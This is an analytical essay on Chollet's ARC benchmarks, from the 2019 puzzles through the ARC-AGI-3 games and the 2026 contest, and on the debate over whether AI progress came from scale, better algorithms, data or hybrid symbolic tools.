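Chollet argued that skill at a single task shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or training data. A program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could play very well, but it would be no better prepared for a different game. He thought the deep networks of 2019 worked much the same way. For example, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat OpenAI Five at Dota within days of its public release.

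His full definition uses the mathematics of program length, but he also gave a rough version. Each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest solution that works in training needs many changes before it works in the test. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks but one needs a tenth as much knowledge and experience, that one counts as ten times as intelligent. Only information relevant to the task counts, so unrelated knowledge, such as French history, barely lowers a system's intelligence score.

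Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet designed his puzzles to limit them. The puzzles give only a few examples and rely on knowledge that people have from infancy, such as what an object is, how to count to ten and what symmetry looks like.

By then Chollet had softened his 2017 position, allowing that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly. He had also added a level, "broad" generalisation, between local and extreme. It means handling unforeseen situations within one wide category of tasks, as a robot would have to do to make coffee in any kitchen. He designed the ARC puzzles to test this level.

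### A puzzle in one row

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, had 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 of them secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, with every square correct. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version with a single row, where 0 is empty, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

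| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 2 1 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 1 0 0 2 | 0 1 2 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 1 0 0 0 2 | 1 2 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 2 0 0 0 0 1 | ? |

The first example fits the rule "move red two squares to the right". The second doesn't, but both examples fit "move red to the middle". The third doesn't fit either rule, which leaves "move red towards blue until they touch", so the answer is 0 0 0 0 0 2 1. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

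Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to make a meaningful start on ARC. Three people with high IQs had tried the puzzles, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. Chollet called his claims about the test "highly speculative" and warned that someone might find a shortcut.

### From program search to o3

The first ARC contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. It drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the secret puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program searched through combinations of small operations that people had written by hand. For the row above, these might include "find the red square", "move one step" and "repeat until it touches something". It tried one combination after another and kept those that reproduced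 every example. This becomes difficult for longer programs because the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 programs of two steps and 100 million of four.

Large language models did worse than this. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far stronger model in most other ways, scored 5 per cent in 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the contests, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 14 per cent and the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 18 per cent. Chollet argued that this was because a language model stores millions of small programs and fetches the one that suits the prompt, but cannot combine them into a new one.

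During the 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent (ARC Prize, 2024). The main advance was test-time training, in which a network keeps learning after it receives the test puzzle. The system typically makes extra examples by mirroring the grids or swapping their colours, trains on them briefly, and then answers. Mirroring alone would turn the three examples above into six. The network changes its weights for each puzzle, which a language model does not do when it learns from its prompt.

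Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had not published. Such a model can write down a possible rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) show how much this cost:

| | Score | Attempts per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
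| o3, cheaper setting | 75.7% | 6 | $26 |
| o3, expensive setting | 87.5% | 1,024 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and it later sold a different version. Costs have varied widely since then. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC methods, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

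Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. OpenAI had not published its method, but he speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, with another model evaluating which were promising. That would make it a kind of program search, with programs written in ordinary language. He had stronger evidence that a bigger GPT-4 would not have achieved the same result, since four years of larger models had gained only five points. He did not consider o3 human-level general intelligence, because it failed some puzzles that people find easy.

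### Harder puzzles, and possible practice

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but used rules with more steps, and people took about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize tested it on more than 400 people without special training to make sure people could solve every puzzle.

The ARC-AGI-2 contest also tested economy by limiting programs to about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. The 2025 winners, two researchers at NVIDIA, scored 24 per cent at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. They used a fairly small model with 4 billion weights, trained it on artificial puzzles and then trained it further during the test.

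Much smaller systems also did surprisingly well. ARC Prize reported that a network with only 7 million weights, which repeatedly revises its own answer, scored about 45 per cent on the original ARC and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program search with no neural network, which solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. They then combined it with NVIDIA's system and scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, which supports the case for hybrids.

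By 2026, ARC Prize suspected that the large commercial models had in effect been practising for ARC. ARC files represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour or mentioned ARC. A company can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The model's skill would then again come from large amounts of data, even if the test puzzles stayed secret. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems.

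### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided words, familiar symbols and anything close to an existing video game. They also made the 110 unpublished games different from the public ones and harder. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two completed it on their first attempt.

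The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (actions by a good human player / actions by the program)²

A program that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. A program that presses buttons at random until something works therefore scores almost nothing. Later levels count for more.

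The best models also scored almost nothing at first, but this changed within months:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

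### Which score counts?

A language model plays a game through a surrounding program, called a harness, which sends it the current grid and some of the history and carries out the action it chooses. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept a record of moves with brief notes, but dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn.

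OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that summarises old history instead of deleting it. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new score with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but the public games are easier, so the comparison favours OpenAI.

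The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same difference in setup. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the provider's adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long histories.

The argument for the standard setup is that it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also worried that scores achieved with a clever harness would reflect the intelligence of its designers. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet rejected software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it. He said general settings that any customer can use were acceptable, as long as testers reported them along with the cost.

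The adapter score is the better guide to whether a system can adapt to a new game, because the people who set the human standard could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and the adapter adds no knowledge of the games. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies. The gap between the two scores suggests that Astra's notes omitted much of what it had worked out.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. The shorthand is close to the explicit symbols that Marcus had wanted engineers to build in, but Astra developed it while playing.

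Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive. The adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $20 for each game they solved.

### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen had won on ARC-AGI-2 by solving 91.25 per cent of the secret puzzles, up from 24 per cent for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize, which nobody had won before. Tufa Labs won the separate contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent, but the grand prize for those games remains unclaimed. All these systems ran without internet access, so they could not use the large commercial models.

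*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which used an open Chinese language model compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For the puzzles, several copies of the model separately wrote and tested programs that turned inputs into outputs, and another copy reviewed and revised their answers. For the games, each copy tested its guesses with a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts that it could consult later. The entry scored 87.22 per cent on the puzzles and 75.56 per cent on the games on the public leaderboards. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and found that no single component explained the results.

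The entry combines methods from earlier years. It searches for a program, as the 2020 winner did, but a language model proposes the candidates, so it doesn't have to try millions of them blindly. Chollet had described this kind of combination in 2017 and again in 2019, when he suggested that searching for programs could solve ARC.

### Did the test keep moving?

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the questions of whether ARC-AGI-3 would end up as a historical footnote and what that would mean for its successor. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

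The foundation openly says that it changes its target, because it wants to measure whatever gap remains between people and machines. Chollet wrote in 2024 that human-level AI will exist when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He had already suggested in 2019 that a better test would let the solver interact with the task, so ARC-AGI-3's interactive format was not just a response to AI's success on earlier puzzles.

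Replacing a solved test helps researchers look for remaining weaknesses, but it also makes a low score on the newest version poor evidence of a lasting limit. The original ARC remained unsolved for about five years, until o3. Contest programs took less than two years to pass 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its release.

That speed also counts against the foundation's argument, made when it launched the games, that reasoning models do well only where they have enough knowledge of a subject and training with exact feedback. Astra then did well on games designed to make such knowledge useless. It may have trained on many similar invented games, which outsiders cannot check, but the designers had tried to make each game different from all the others.

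The results refute Chollet's 2017 claim that deep learning could manage only local generalisation, at least for networks that reason at length before they act. They do not establish extreme generalisation, which would have to extend to many different subjects. The games all use a small grid and a few buttons, and most take a person only minutes. A system that masters them has shown the broad generalisation that ARC was meant to test, but it might still need thousands of attempts at Chollet's example of landing a rocket on the moon.

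## Did the later gains come from scale alone?

Both sides of the 2018 argument can cite GPT-6 Astra, which nearly mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, as support for their views. Its core is a neural network trained by gradient descent, as LeCun wanted. It also works through problems step by step in words and symbols, which is closer to what Marcus and Chollet wanted.

Most defenders of deep learning, including LeCun, had not said that scale alone would be enough. The later record would support their side only if most of the gains came from larger networks and more training, and most of the rest came from what the systems learned for themselves. It would support Marcus's side only if networks stopped improving until engineers gave them explicit symbols, rules or search.

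### What changed after 2018

Seven changes separate the leading systems of 2026 from the ones Marcus criticised in January 2018:

| Change | Early example | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google's translation system, 2017 | A network built around attention |
| Pretraining on text | GPT, 2018 | Learning to predict the next token, without labels |
| More compute and data | GPT-3, 2020 | More than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 |
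| Human feedback | InstructGPT, 2022 | Rewards based on people's rankings of answers |
| Code execution and other tools | ChatGPT's code interpreter, 2023 | Ordinary programs do part of the work |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | o1, 2024 | Rewards for answers that a computer can check |
| More computation per answer | o1, 2024 | Long written reasoning before the answer |

Only the growth in compute and data is scale in the ordinary sense, but some of the other changes gave companies new ways to use computing power. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress at OpenAI did not come from a larger round of pretraining. The company was scaling up reinforcement learning instead.

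### How much came from better algorithms?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, then adjusted the formula DeepMind had fitted for Chinchilla so that each weight and each training token could count for more every year as methods improved. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

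They combined the two effects like this:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in efficiency

Between 2014 and 2023, physical compute grew about a million-fold, and better algorithms had the same effect as a further increase of about 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Measured in doublings, slightly under two-thirds of that growth came from physical compute.

Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and averaged how much each factor improved the predictions. Larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement, depending on the pair. Between a Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, they accounted for about 93 per cent.

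The factor of 22,000 is uncertain because it comes from extending an annual rate over nine years. No two models in the data differed in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000. Compute and algorithms also improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured the gains by training small Transformers with and without various improvements. They also compared them with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the Transformer. The improvements they tested in combination reduced the compute needed at that size by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

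The researchers then varied the amount of compute. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. They extended these curves to the budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360, made up roughly as follows:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer
- 3.7 from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data
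- 2.6 from the other improvements they counted

On a small budget of 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20. The same ideas therefore help a company that can afford a huge training run far more than they help a university department.

This also makes the speed of algorithmic progress hard to define. If a company trained a larger Transformer every year without changing its algorithm, its models would seem to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM given the same compute, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size. They would not become any more efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

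Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had only 29 million weights, and they acknowledged that better settings might have helped the LSTM. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accused them of "heroically extrapolating" but still thought they had found part of the explanation. He also accepted that his own estimate might be several times too fast, and suspected that much of what researchers had called algorithmic progress came from better data.

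*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested that suspicion by combining public training recipes with public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data saved a factor of 12, and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The models were small and the test questions easy, so the balance may differ for the largest models. Patel and Han also thought many recipe changes mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot show.

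It therefore makes little sense to give scale and algorithms fixed shares of the credit. The Transformer would have been a modest improvement on the small computers of 2012, and recurrent networks would have wasted most of the compute available in 2023. This fits Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" that the winning methods are those that can use more computing. The evidence gives Marcus less support, because all the improvements in these studies were to neural networks, their training or their data, and none added explicit symbols.

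However, the studies cover only pretraining. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though each answer took more compute to produce. Neither the studies nor this estimate includes the effect of giving a model tools.

### Are the new systems hybrids?

Marcus's case centres on models' use of tools. In 2025, he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 owed much of their success to the programs they could run. An interpreter for a language such as Python stores explicit variables and applies exact rules to them, which is what he had wanted to add to neural networks. You On AI's *Gary Marcus* quotes the claim that some recent systems had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI".

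Tools make a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4 per cent without tools and 38.6 per cent with them. The models in Koplow and colleagues' experiment likewise went from nearly always failing on long formulas to nearly always succeeding when they could run code. In each comparison the network was the same with and without tools, so this is the kind of evidence Marcus needs.

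But an interpreter only runs the code it is given. Programmers had used interpreters for decades without getting a machine that could turn an ordinary request into a working program. The network supplied that ability, which it learned mostly by predicting text and then practising. Learning without labels did much more to solve the problems Marcus had listed than he expected in 2018, when he wrote that it would not solve them by itself.

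In 2024, DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which wrote proofs in formal languages that a computer could check. People first had to translate the problems into those languages. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard with language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Here, a more conventional network did better than a hybrid. But DeepMind's new system explored several solutions in parallel, which is a form of search, so the result fits Chollet's argument better than Marcus's.

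Marcus used GPT-2's failures as evidence against neural networks, even though GPT-2 also produced strings of symbols. This weakens a reply he could make, that written reasoning is itself symbol manipulation, because by that standard no language model was ever purely neural.

A system that runs code is a hybrid, and Marcus was right that exact calculation is often best left to an ordinary program. But he overestimated how much engineers would have to design. They provided general tools and a way to practise, and the network learned when and how to use the tools.

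### The wall of 2022

Marcus had restated his case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that they measured how well models predicted words rather than how well they comprehended. He also thought deep learning was best suited to tasks where rough results are good enough. Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025) that Sam Altman responded, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic."

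GPT-4 appeared a year after the essay and was far more capable than GPT-3. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but marked most of his claims "still true". The only change he would make was to soften the essay's title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all.

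Some of those marks were fair. AI had not replaced radiologists, despite Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training them. Language models still invented facts. But Marcus also wrote that self-driving cars had seen "no commercial rollout", although Waymo had been carrying paying passengers without a driver for more than three years. To show that AI had stopped improving, he would have needed scores that stayed flat as models grew, rather than a list of things AI still could not do.

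### Did pretraining run out of steam?

Better evidence of that kind came in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus told Hoffmann that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

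OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 36.7 per cent on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 87.3 per cent for the small reasoning model o3-mini. More pretraining had clearly helped, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had helped much more at a lower price. The reports were therefore largely right about pretraining at OpenAI, but AI was not stalling. SemiAnalysis later wrote that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, so pretraining may not have reached its limit.

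GPT-5's poor launch in August 2025 turned out to be a bad guide to the next year's progress. The model disappointed many users. In *‘It’s almost tragic’*, Lichtenberg (2025) reported Altman's admission that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release, and thought the backlash was validating Marcus. GPT-6 Astra came out thirteen months later and succeeded on ARC-AGI-3.

Two prominent researchers also questioned scaling that autumn. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Marcus welcomed Sutton's criticism, but the two wanted opposite remedies. Sutton thought language models relied too much on the huge amount of human knowledge in their training text, while Marcus wanted to build more human knowledge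 into them.

Later results only partly support Sutton. Companies have increasingly relied on reinforcement learning, or learning from consequences, but they apply it to networks that first learned from human text. His point about learning after release has held up better. Even the language models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 adapted to each game without changing their weights.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever divided the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). The rapid gains of 2026 do not settle whether he was right, because companies spent far more on computing that year and published little about their methods. The gains may have required new ideas as well as larger budgets.

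### The AI100 report

The expert panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an assessment of the field every five years, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel credited scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but thought scaling was running into shortages of data and compute. Constantin (2026) adds in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

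More time to reason also takes more computing, so this would partly be another form of scaling. The data shortage is a more serious concern. Patel and Han pointed out that most of the data improvements they measured came from choosing better pages from the same crawl of the web, which can only improve the data so much. They did not test whether text written by AI could make up for the shortage.

The panel's warning is too recent to judge. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were still rising in December, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise came from extra compute. The panel expected its report to be out of date by the time anyone read it.

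### Profit and reliability

The AI100 panel also found that AI was "not yet paying its way". Marcus had shifted much of his argument to profitability. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argued that profits were still hard to make because companies were using similar methods and competing on price, while training costs kept rising. He cited a report that one family of Claude models had cost $10 billion to develop. He also thought the models were still too unreliable to justify the trillions going into them.

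Marcus admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, but thought the end might be near. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 per cent in six months. Part of the recent fall followed the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who returned ten days after Marcus's article, NPR reported. Even a lasting crash would mostly be evidence about prices and profits. Railways kept working after many of their early investors lost their money, and a network can likewise write programs even if running it loses money.

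### Bets on the outcome

In 2022, Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no human-level AI by the end of 2029, and supporters raised the stake to $500,000. In 2024, he offered to bet $1 million against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. Musk took neither bet, though Marcus would almost certainly have won the second.

In December 2024, Marcus did make a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The terms favor Marcus, who risks less money and needs AI to fail at only three tasks.

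The bet is still open. Learning a new video game within hours and turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check now both look achievable. Three other tasks require AI to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human help. If it fails at all three, Brundage loses even if it can do everything else on the list. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis might count as a Nobel-caliber discovery, and the result could then depend on how the judges rate a novel written by AI.
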